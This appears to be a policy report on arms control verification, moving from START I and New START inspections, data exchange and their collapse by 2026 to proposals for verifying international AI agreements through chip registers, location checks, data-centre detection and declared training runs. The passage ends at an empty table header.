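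That leaves two explanations for the absence of proven large-scale cheating: either there was none, or nobody found it. How far the absence should reassure anyone depends on how likely the monitoring was to find a store. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that one exists. If fifteen years of monitoring had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, finding nothing cuts the suspicion to about 1 per cent:

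(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

If the chance of finding it was 20 per cent, the suspicion falls only to about 8 per cent. The first case is closer to the situation for silos and submarines, and the second may be closer to the situation for missiles in an unknown warehouse. The American assessments of 1992 had made much the same distinction.

Inspections probably did little to improve the odds of finding anything hidden in a warehouse. Either government could refuse a visit to an undeclared site, and according to the Army paper, such visits were unlikely because of their political consequences. Most of the searching therefore depended on satellites and other national technical means. Paula DeSutter, Gottemoeller's predecessor, called the American infrastructure for this "broken" in a July 2010 lecture, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report*. She was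 speaking to an audience sceptical of New START and may have exaggerated, but if she was even partly right, the lack of findings in the later years is weaker evidence of compliance.

Russia also had little reason to cheat. It was struggling to pay for shelters for the missiles it had declared, and its forces had fallen below the launcher limit years early. In 2002 it agreed with the United States on deeper cuts than START I required. Russia would probably have stayed within the limits under much weaker monitoring, so its good record is weaker evidence that the same rules would have restrained a richer or more ambitious rival.

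## New START and the end of data exchange, 2010 to 2026

For fourteen months after START I expired in December 2009, neither the United States nor Russia had a right to inspect the other's strategic weapons or to receive regular data about them. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed a successor, New START, in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The new treaty kept START I's system of declarations, notifications and inspections but changed how the two sides counted warheads. This made the official warhead total more accurate, but the total became much harder to check once Russia stopped sending data in 2023.

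### Counting what each missile carried

START I counted every deployed missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile, a number that could differ between missiles and change over time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). The treaty still used an artificial figure for bombers, one warhead each, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on them.

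Under New START, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads twice a year, with a figure for each missile base. Inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, where the host gave them a list of the number of re-entry vehicles on each missile. They chose one missile to inspect only after receiving the list. START I inspectors had needed to confirm only that a missile carried no more re-entry vehicles than the number attributed to it, but New START inspectors checked that the number on the list was correct.

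If a state has 100 silo missiles of a type that can carry up to six warheads, START I's rules count them as 600 warheads, a total anyone can work out by counting silos. Under New START, the same missiles might carry 100 warheads or 600, and the silos look the same from above either way. The other side therefore depends on the owner's declaration and on inspections to catch a false one.

| Measure | START I | New START |
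|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | No single limit | 800 |
| Warheads | 6,000, attributed by type | 1,550, as actually loaded on missiles |
| Separate limits on heavy and mobile ICBMs | Yes | None |
| Throw-weight | 3,600 tonnes | No limit |
| Spare missiles | 250 for mobile launchers | No limit, but only at permitted kinds of site |
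| Unique identifiers | Mobile ICBMs | All ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers |
| Telemetry | Open on every test flight, with listed exceptions | Exchange for up to five launches a year |
| Missile plants | Permanent monitors at some gates | No permanent monitors |

The Congressional Research Service attributes the simpler rules partly to better relations. In 2010 the two governments worried less about elaborate cheating than they had in the 1980s and wanted a cheaper system. The United States also wanted more freedom to choose its own mix of weapons.

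The public learned less under New START than under START I. The first figures released under the new treaty listed 521 deployed Russian missiles and bombers but did not break them down by type. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* criticized the omission because it made it impossible to see which missiles Russia had cut.

### More serial numbers, but no one at the factory gate

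Under START I, a spare silo missile or SLBM at a declared storage site had no identifier that the other side could look up. New START required a unique identifier for every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber. The owner still applied the identifier, but the other side could now track each missile in the database. A spare missile at an unlisted site, or at a site other than the one recorded for it, would be a violation.

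Permanent monitoring by American officers at the Votkinsk missile plant ended when START I expired, and New START did not restore it. Instead, it required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant, which allowed the Americans to watch the gate by satellite.

More missiles had unique identifiers under New START than under START I. But the Americans now learned a new missile's number from a Russian notification, and they did not see the missile itself until an inspector happened to visit the base or storage site where it was kept.

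One reason to give up the monitors was that only Russia still made mobile ICBMs, so the burden would have fallen on Russia alone. Another was that New START had no separate limit on mobile missiles or spares, so a count at the gate was no longer needed to verify such a limit. A count would still have helped the Americans notice any missiles that Russia left out of the database.

### Telemetry by agreement

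START I had required each side to broadcast its telemetry openly on every test flight and hand over the tapes. Under New START, the two sides agreed each year in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the successor to START I's commission, how many of the previous year's launches to exchange data on. The number had to be the same for both sides, up to five each.

Under the treaty's telemetry annex (U.S. Department of Defense text), the testing state decided before each launch whether to consider it for the exchange. If so, the state had to announce the frequencies and broadcast without encryption. On any other launch it could use "any method of denying access" to the signal. Because the exchange covered at most five launches a year, a state that made twelve could hide the data from at least seven. It could also encrypt the data from every flight of a new missile and offer only data from an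 old one.

The data were also less useful. The testing state still had to explain how the bits were arranged into words and frames, but the annex did not require START I's acceleration profile, or names and scales for the acceleration and separation measurements. It also ruled out any exchange of data from re-entry vehicles.

The tapes could also arrive much later than under START I, which had set a final deadline of 65 days after a launch. The commission had the first 120 days of each year to discuss the previous year's launches, and each side then had to deliver the tapes within 60 days of the commission's decision. Data from a launch on 1 January could therefore arrive as late as about 545 days afterward.

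In the 2010 Senate debate, critics of the treaty argued that the United States was giving up knowledge it could not easily replace. Russia was developing new missiles, and open telemetry had shown American analysts how such missiles performed and how many re-entry vehicles they released. The United States was not testing new long-range missiles of its own, so Russia had less to lose if full exchange ended.

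The treaty's defenders replied that New START did not need telemetry, because it had dropped the throw-weight limit and the attributed warhead numbers that telemetry had helped to verify. Inspectors instead checked how many warheads were actually on the missiles they inspected.

This is a good answer about verification, but it does not fully answer the critics. A missile that carries three warheads today may be able to carry six, and New START counted only the three. Telemetry would have helped the Americans estimate the unused capacity, which mattered little while the limits held but would matter a good deal if they ended.

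### From a pandemic to a suspension

Both governments suspended inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Inspections never resumed. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) dates Russia's last notice of an inspection visit to 25 February 2020. The United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022, but in August Russia refused to accept an American team. Russia also stopped attending the commission, the only forum where the two sides could have settled the matter.

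President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, and formal notice reached Washington on 28 February. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and he wanted Britain and France to join arms control talks. NTI's *Risky Business* quotes another Russian condition, "honest efforts toward general de-escalation", which, like the other demands, did not concern missile data.

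Russia's official account includes complaints about the treaty itself. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the Foreign Ministry blames American missile defences, which it says went against the link between offensive and defensive weapons in the treaty's preamble. It also accuses the United States of breaches serious enough to prevent full implementation, and of a hostile policy that had fundamentally changed the security situation.

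The United States called the suspension legally invalid and said Russia remained bound by the treaty. It then withheld some of its own information to induce Russia to comply, and described these steps as lawful, proportionate and reversible.

| Measure | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused an American team in August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas from 1 June 2023 |
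| Six-monthly data | Sent no update in March 2023 | Withheld its update from 30 March 2023 |
| Notifications | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry | Refused to meet to agree on launches | Announced on 1 June 2023 that it would provide none |
| The three main limits | Promised to keep them | Promised to keep them |

The United States still shared some information. In May 2023 it published its own totals for the three limits, a small part of the data it had withheld. It also kept giving Russia advance notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. These notices help prevent false alarms, which is useful to both governments even when they don't trust each other's warhead counts.

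### What American intelligence could still establish

Until 2022 the United States certified each year that Russia was complying with New START. The official assessments then became less certain, first when inspections stopped and again when declarations stopped.

In September 2022 Russia still sent its data and declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States said in its report on that year that it could not determine that Russia had complied throughout, because no inspector had been able to check. It still judged that Russia was likely under the limit.

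By 2024 Russia was no longer providing declarations. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale that year. It also judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of the time. The report listed American eliminations individually, including six Minuteman IIIs and eight Trident II first stages, but could give no totals for Russia and no details of Russian reductions.

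The 1992 assessments had also noted that satellites can count launchers but not the warheads under a nose cone. Russia's compliance was harder to judge, too, because its last declared total of 1,549 warheads was so close to the limit of 1,550. An error of 1 per cent, or about 15 warheads, could put Russia on either side of the limit. If Russia had last declared 1,300, the same percentage error would have left the Americans confident that it was complying. Their inability to certify Russia's compliance in 2024 is therefore weaker evidence against satellite monitoring than it first appears.

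According to the State Department, it had lost the warhead figures for each base and the number of warheads on particular missiles, which national technical means could not supply. The notifications had also helped analysts follow changes from week to week. For example, when a submarine enters long-term maintenance and its crew unloads the missiles, their warheads leave the deployed total. A satellite may show the submarine in the yard, but not how many warheads its missiles carried. If it had 16 missiles, the total would fall by 48 if each carried three warheads, or by 64 if each carried four.

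According to the report, renewed inspections and data exchanges would not have removed all doubt about the exact number, but inspections were still useful as a deterrent to false declarations.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, successive American reports after the suspension found no large-scale activity above the limits. That is a real success for national monitoring, but the intelligence agencies could also draw on Russian declarations up to September 2022, inspection results up to 2020, and most of what they had learned from START I. The assessment for 2024 shows how well satellites and other national means could monitor a force that analysts already knew well, about two years after the last declaration. As the declarations age, judgements about warheads based on the same instruments will probably become less confident.

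An earlier gap, between the last START I data from July 2009 and the first New START data published in 2011, gives a rough idea of how accurate estimates of launcher numbers remain without new data. The Federation of American Scientists, which had no access to secret intelligence, had estimated that Russia had 534 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia declared 521, a difference of 2.5 per cent. The federation thought its error might come partly from submarines that did not have a full load of missiles.

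The State Department did not find that the Russian violations, or any strategic imbalance, threatened American national security. It called the doubt about whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit "a serious compliance concern", but it did not publish a figure for "small number" or "large-scale". So, as in 1992, outsiders cannot tell how many extra warheads the United States could have missed.

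### After 5 February 2026

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for at least another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*), but the United States never formally replied. The proposal covered only the numerical limits and would not have restored the data exchange or inspections.

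Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary responsible for arms control, explained why the United States had let New START's limits lapse in a speech the day after they expired. The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) reproduces the speech. He objected mainly to what the treaty limited, and only secondarily to how well compliance could be checked. He said that China was expanding its arsenal under no limits, and that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and new systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He granted that data exchanges and inspections had provided "some level of verification".

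Russia initially said that neither side was bound any longer. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal agreement to keep the limits for six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Later that month, Antiwar.com reported that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, had denied knowing of any "gentlemen's agreement".

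Russia has made a conditional promise, but the United States has made none. In July the Russian ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to use its reserve capacity and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*, Russian state broadcaster). Neither side makes declarations, so each has to use its own intelligence to judge whether the other has exceeded the old limits.

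That makes the number of warheads a missile can carry more important than it was under the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, warned senators just before it expired that Russia might add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. Better telemetry from Russia's newer missiles would have helped American analysts estimate how many it could add. The 2010 critics' argument looks stronger on this point than it did when people expected the limits to hold.

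The exchange of launch notices has survived. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on states to give at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as confused and legally unsound, but said that Russia and the United States already exchange such notices, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Giving notice of a launch does not oblige the testing state to leave its telemetry readable, and since February New START no longer does either.

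Negotiations on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. The statement also set no date for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks, which may or may not signal a change.

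National technical means also lost some legal protection in February 2026, when New START expired along with the bans on interference and concealment it had taken over from START I. During the suspension, Russia had pledged to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, and American analysts were trying to check that it did. Now each government can change its forces without breaking a treaty limit or telling the other.

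The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* uses a 2025 estimate by the Federation of American Scientists of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. The estimate includes weapons thought to be held at bomber bases, while New START counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of how many weapons were stored for it, so the estimate does not show that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550. An analyst would need to know how many warheads are on Russia's missiles to compare the two numbers properly, and Russia last declared that in September 2022.

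## Proposals to declare AI chips and data centres

Researchers have proposed an agreement on AI chips that borrows methods from the nuclear data exchange, which has ended. States would declare the chips used to develop advanced AI, report when the chips move, and let others check. No such agreement exists yet.

### Why the proposals start with chips

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. For the most advanced models, they use thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, at once. Chips are usually measured against the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, so a chip twice as fast counts as two "H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and a data centre with 10,000 of them needs about 10 megawatts.

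Inspectors can count chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines that serve them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and even small ones could matter because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. The chips come from a narrow supply chain, which is easier to monitor.

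### From a nuclear case study to a draft treaty

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gave an early, detailed account of the parallel with nuclear treaties. Baker found that the strongest monitoring systems, including START I's, had no known major failures. An earlier system for checking that states without nuclear weapons did not build them focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

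Baker concluded that verifying AI treaties could become about as difficult as problems that states had already managed. This would first require secure, affordable ways to inspect chips and a modest verification system that governments could expand later. Secrecy need not rule out verification, since the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear bases were.

In an appendix, Baker outlined a scheme in which states would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, and would also declare their chip-making machines. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random from a site's list and ask to see those chips. Each chip would have to stay at a site for a minimum period, so that an operator could not claim that every chip the inspectors asked for had just left. Chip plants might have permanent monitors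 at their gates, as missile plants did. Baker offered the scheme to show that such checks were possible and did not recommend it as policy.

Later proposals differ mainly in what they add to the declarations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, five of which a state could use without the other side's permission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three rely on chips or devices attached to them, and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. This scheme uses satellite images only as a supplement, whereas START I could hardly have worked without them.

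Most of the proposals include an inventory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, seven of which include a register of chip locations.

### The register and the transfer notices

The closest counterpart to START I's Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It cites START I's exchange of coordinates and site diagrams as a precedent. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt development of AI far more capable than humans.

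| | START I | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| First full declaration after entry into force | Within 30 days | Within 120 days |
| Full updates | Every six months | At least every 90 days |
| Contents | Numbers, types, locations and technical data; serial numbers for mobile missiles | Numbers, types, locations and connections between chips; serial numbers or other identifiers "where available" |
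| Movements | Notice before or after, depending on the weapon | 14 days' notice, and prior approval |
| Disposal | Notice, then an agreed procedure | Supervised destruction and a certificate |
| New production | Monitors at the gates of some missile plants | Tracking from fabrication to installation |
| Who receives the data | The other parties | A joint technical body |

The register would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Owners could keep smaller groups elsewhere but could not rotate them among sites to evade monitoring, a tactic similar to the "hot bunking" that worried American analysts of mobile missiles. Under the draft, states should also keep AI chips separate from other computers where they can, which it compares to START I's ban on basing ICBMs at space-launch sites.

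The rule on transfers is much stricter than START I's, which required only notice. The draft's technical body would have to approve every planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country. This would make unexplained movements easier to spot. It would also involve an international office in routine business decisions, and a company might not want to wait two weeks for approval to replace a failed server.

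The draft leaves part of verification to the United States and China rather than to a neutral inspectorate. The two countries would form the first Executive Council, each could veto the technical body's decisions, and each would keep collecting its own intelligence. The council, which would decide by consensus, would also approve inspections of suspicious sites. Read literally, this rule would let either country block an inspection of its own territory, as either side could under START I.

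### An inventory that almost balances

Suppose a country first declares 2 million AI chips, each equal to an H100. A year later, inspectors try to reconcile the records:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Declared at the start of the year | 2,000,000 |
| Made during the year | + 1,200,000 |
| Exported | − 400,000 |
| Scrapped, with certificates | − 9,000 |
| **Expected at the end of the year** | **2,791,000** |
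| Installed in declared data centres | 2,700,000 |
| In declared warehouses or in transit | 63,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **28,000** |

The figure for scrapped chips assumes that 0.45 per cent fail each year. That was the replacement rate among 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

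The discrepancy in the accounts is only 1 per cent, but the missing chips would have cost about $875 million at 2025 prices. Based on the draft treaty's figures, these chips could perform the amount of training it prohibits in about ten hours.

A 1 per cent error in a count of 300 missiles is three missiles, too few to matter much between two large nuclear forces. But if an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, a state may be able to break it with 1 per cent of its chips, so a 1 per cent error in counting chips is much more serious.

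The gap does not prove that anyone has cheated. Suppose each of the large entries has a typical error of 0.5 per cent, and the errors are independent. The opening stock could easily be wrong by 10,000 chips, production by 6,000, exports by 2,000 and the installed total by 13,500. Together they give a typical error of:

√(10,000² + 6,000² + 2,000² + 13,500²) ≈ 18,000 chips

If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest country would show a shortfall of 28,000 or more about one year in 17. Inspectors would make false accusations if they treated every such gap as a violation, but a state that knew they tolerated gaps of this size could divert a few thousand chips a year.

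Serial numbers would help a great deal, because inspectors would have a list of the 28,000 chips and the last recorded owner of each. If the discrepancy was a clerical mistake, the owners should be able to show inspectors most of the chips. But the accounts would still balance if the country had hidden 100,000 chips before its first declaration, just as START I's accounts could not reveal an old secret store of missiles.

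Few governments could do this calculation today. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has records of shipments but generally not of what is in each data centre now. One exception is a programme that requires approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

### Chip identifiers and location checks

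Large numbers are less of a problem inside a declared data centre, because inspectors can check a random sample. Suppose a site lists 100,000 chips and 1 per cent are missing. If inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. That chance would be almost the same for a million chips with 1 per cent missing.

But inspectors have to know that they are looking at a real chip, and a serial number alone cannot prove it. START I's serial numbers had the same weakness. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law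 firm during an inspection.

Modern AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key, so inspectors can test them in a way they could not test missile canisters. An inspector can switch on a chip and send it a random message, and the chip uses the key to compute a reply that a sticker or an empty case cannot produce. This check is closer to the tamper-resistant tags that START I's negotiators gave up than to the serial numbers they adopted.

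The test fails if someone extracts the key, because another device can then impersonate the chip. Under a treaty, American and Chinese inspectors might also distrust an identity that a company from the other country had built into a chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside the chip.

The same key can help check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the owner may have sent the signal by a roundabout route.

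An owner with an unusually fast internet line can also make a chip seem closer than it is if the checker estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. Someone who takes over a timing server can falsify the result directly. A chip in a crate cannot reply, so the method does not cover shipping and storage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest building many servers near countries where the risk of smuggling is high, and registering each chip at a particular site.

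They also propose a check that needs no new chip features. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner that had already smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. The short deadline resembles the one for START I's open displays. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise a relabelled chip or a replica.

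### Finding data centres from outside

None of these checks reaches a chip that nobody has registered. To find those, governments would need satellites, electricity data, sales records and informants.

Public information gives a rough idea of the difficulty. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. The project looked only for large, visible sites, so a thorough search would find more, and intelligence agencies have better tools. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

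Whether a satellite can pick out a data centre depends largely on its cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

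In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, but the result fits what engineers know about cooling. The 28,000 missing chips in the hypothetical inventory would fill three sites of just over 9,000 chips each, all slightly below 10 megawatts.

Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses have similar loads. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

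All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide one, such as building underground, releasing waste heat into a large body of water, or putting the computers inside a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined effort could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A data centre can therefore be as easy to find as a missile silo or as hard to find as a mobile missile, depending on its size and whether its owner tries to hide it.

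Wasil and colleagues suggest that states promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring, as in START I. Such a promise would help satellite monitoring, but it would not make a small data centre easier to tell apart from neighbouring buildings.

Sales records could narrow the search, since manufacturers know their first customers and customs offices record many shipments. But chips often become harder to trace when they pass through small resellers. The records are so poor that Scher and colleagues can only estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025.

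### Many chips, few factories

The Soviet Union declared hundreds of mobile missiles, and the state owned and guarded all of them. AI chips number in the millions, a person can carry one, and private companies use most of them for ordinary business. A government that agreed to declare them would first have to collect the information from its own companies. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might have to use its power to take private property, with compensation, to bring chips into monitored sites. Large data centres could stay in place under their existing owners.

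The number of large sites is more manageable. START I inspectors had about 70 sites to cover in the former Soviet Union. The 2023 estimate for large data centres is several times higher, but the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Baker's rough calculations suggest that chip inspections would cost less than nuclear ones, or at most several times as much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

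The comparison favours chips most in manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-speed memory that the chips need. The draft treaty would require monitoring of memory production as well as processor production, testing and packaging.

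Monitors could compare a count of the memory leaving factories with the number of finished chips, though chip companies may object for commercial reasons. The United States sought similar coverage in START I when it asked to monitor rocket-motor plants.

Under START I, each superpower made its own missiles, but most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which might not be able to sign the proposed treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States, and suggest something similar for chips.

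Monitoring factories would also not cover chips that had already left. Over time, a hidden stock would shrink relative to the world's supply of newer chips, but it could remain dangerous because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of the system to fail as fewer chips are needed.

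### Chip-location law in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, comes closest to creating a legal duty to verify where chips are. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It was not yet law in November, when negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence act. They expected to publish that act's final text in December.

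The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not require surprise visits. The worry is reasonable because an owner who knew the date would have time to borrow chips or set up dummies.

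The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements for location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

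Nvidia's work supports Foster's account. Engineers have tried a basic version of the timing method on H100s, and Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from its response times. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

However, catching smugglers is easier than catching a government. Owners can refuse software updates that add tracking, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chip security would withstand a determined state. They cite an estimate that strong protection would take two to five years to develop, and manufacturers would then have to build it into new chips or add it to old ones.

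In November, the Commerce Department also issued a rule to close a loophole in its chip export controls, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). Export controls and the proposed law would help the United States find American chips abroad, but would not require it to tell any other government how many chips it has at home.

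## Proposals to declare and check AI training runs

A complete chip register would show where a country's chips were, but not what they were computing. An operator can use the same data centre to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. If an agreement limited training, states would therefore also have to declare their training runs, and other states would want a way to check them.

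### What a declaration could contain

No treaty has settled what a declaration of an AI training run should contain. Baker and colleagues propose that organisations with large clusters of AI chips declare what they own and what they use it for. The declarations of use would include the training code, data, intermediate results and finished model, all in a protected form that the other side could test without reading. States would probably also want a short, readable notice of each run. START I similarly separated the notice given before a missile flight test from the telemetry tape provided afterwards.

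| Possible entry | What another state could compare it with | Nearest START I counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Start date and expected length | Power use at the site | Advance notice of a flight test |
| Site and chip identifiers | The chip register | Locations and serial numbers in notifications |
| Number of chips, their speed and the total operations | The total implied by the model's size and data | The calculated acceleration profile |
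| Purpose | The organisation's usual business | No close counterpart |
| Log of code, data and saved copies of the model | Samples that inspectors recompute | Telemetry tapes |
| Later changes, such as further training | The original declaration | Messages that corrected an earlier notice |

Avellar and Grunewald describe checks on declared purpose as an export control tool, with officials asking whether the declared use fits the buyer's line of business. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, which might be true but would justify some questions.

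Developers often keep training a model after the main run, and a declaration that ended with that run would miss this fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make the model more capable, though it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the operations used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Under START I, a state had to announce a flight test but did not need anyone's permission. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require an authority to approve a training run before it begins.

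### Estimating the size of a run

The total number of operations depends on four quantities:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A state declares a run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days:

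20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

The run is at 62 per cent of the limit. But if utilisation was actually 65 per cent, the same chips would have performed 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time, and the run would have broken the treaty. Inspectors can count chips and days fairly easily, but utilisation is harder to observe, much as thrust was the least certain value in American estimates of a missile's throw-weight.

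The model itself provides a second estimate. For many language models, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20.7 trillion tokens would need:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2.07 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

The two estimates agree, so the declaration is at least consistent. However, every number in both of them came from the developer.

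### No signal to intercept

American analysts could compare a Soviet telemetry tape with their own recordings of the flight, but a training run takes place inside a building and broadcasts nothing an outsider can read. A satellite may show that a data centre is in heavy use, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that watching from outside is of limited use for checking compliance with rules about computation. A declared log therefore has to be checked against another independent source.

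Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that the inspecting side has to check:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work followed the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large hidden data centres.

A cheating state needs only one false claim to go undetected, so it will choose the one that is hardest to check. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation of any of the first three but only a 20 per cent chance with the fourth, the whole system has about a 20 per cent chance of catching the state, and improving the first three checks would not raise it.

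Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification to cover each of the four claims more than once. Three of the layers rely on people. The other three are security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, and physical sensors combined with re-running some of the work. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement on its own. The table compares the main methods for checking what happens inside declared data centres.

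| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
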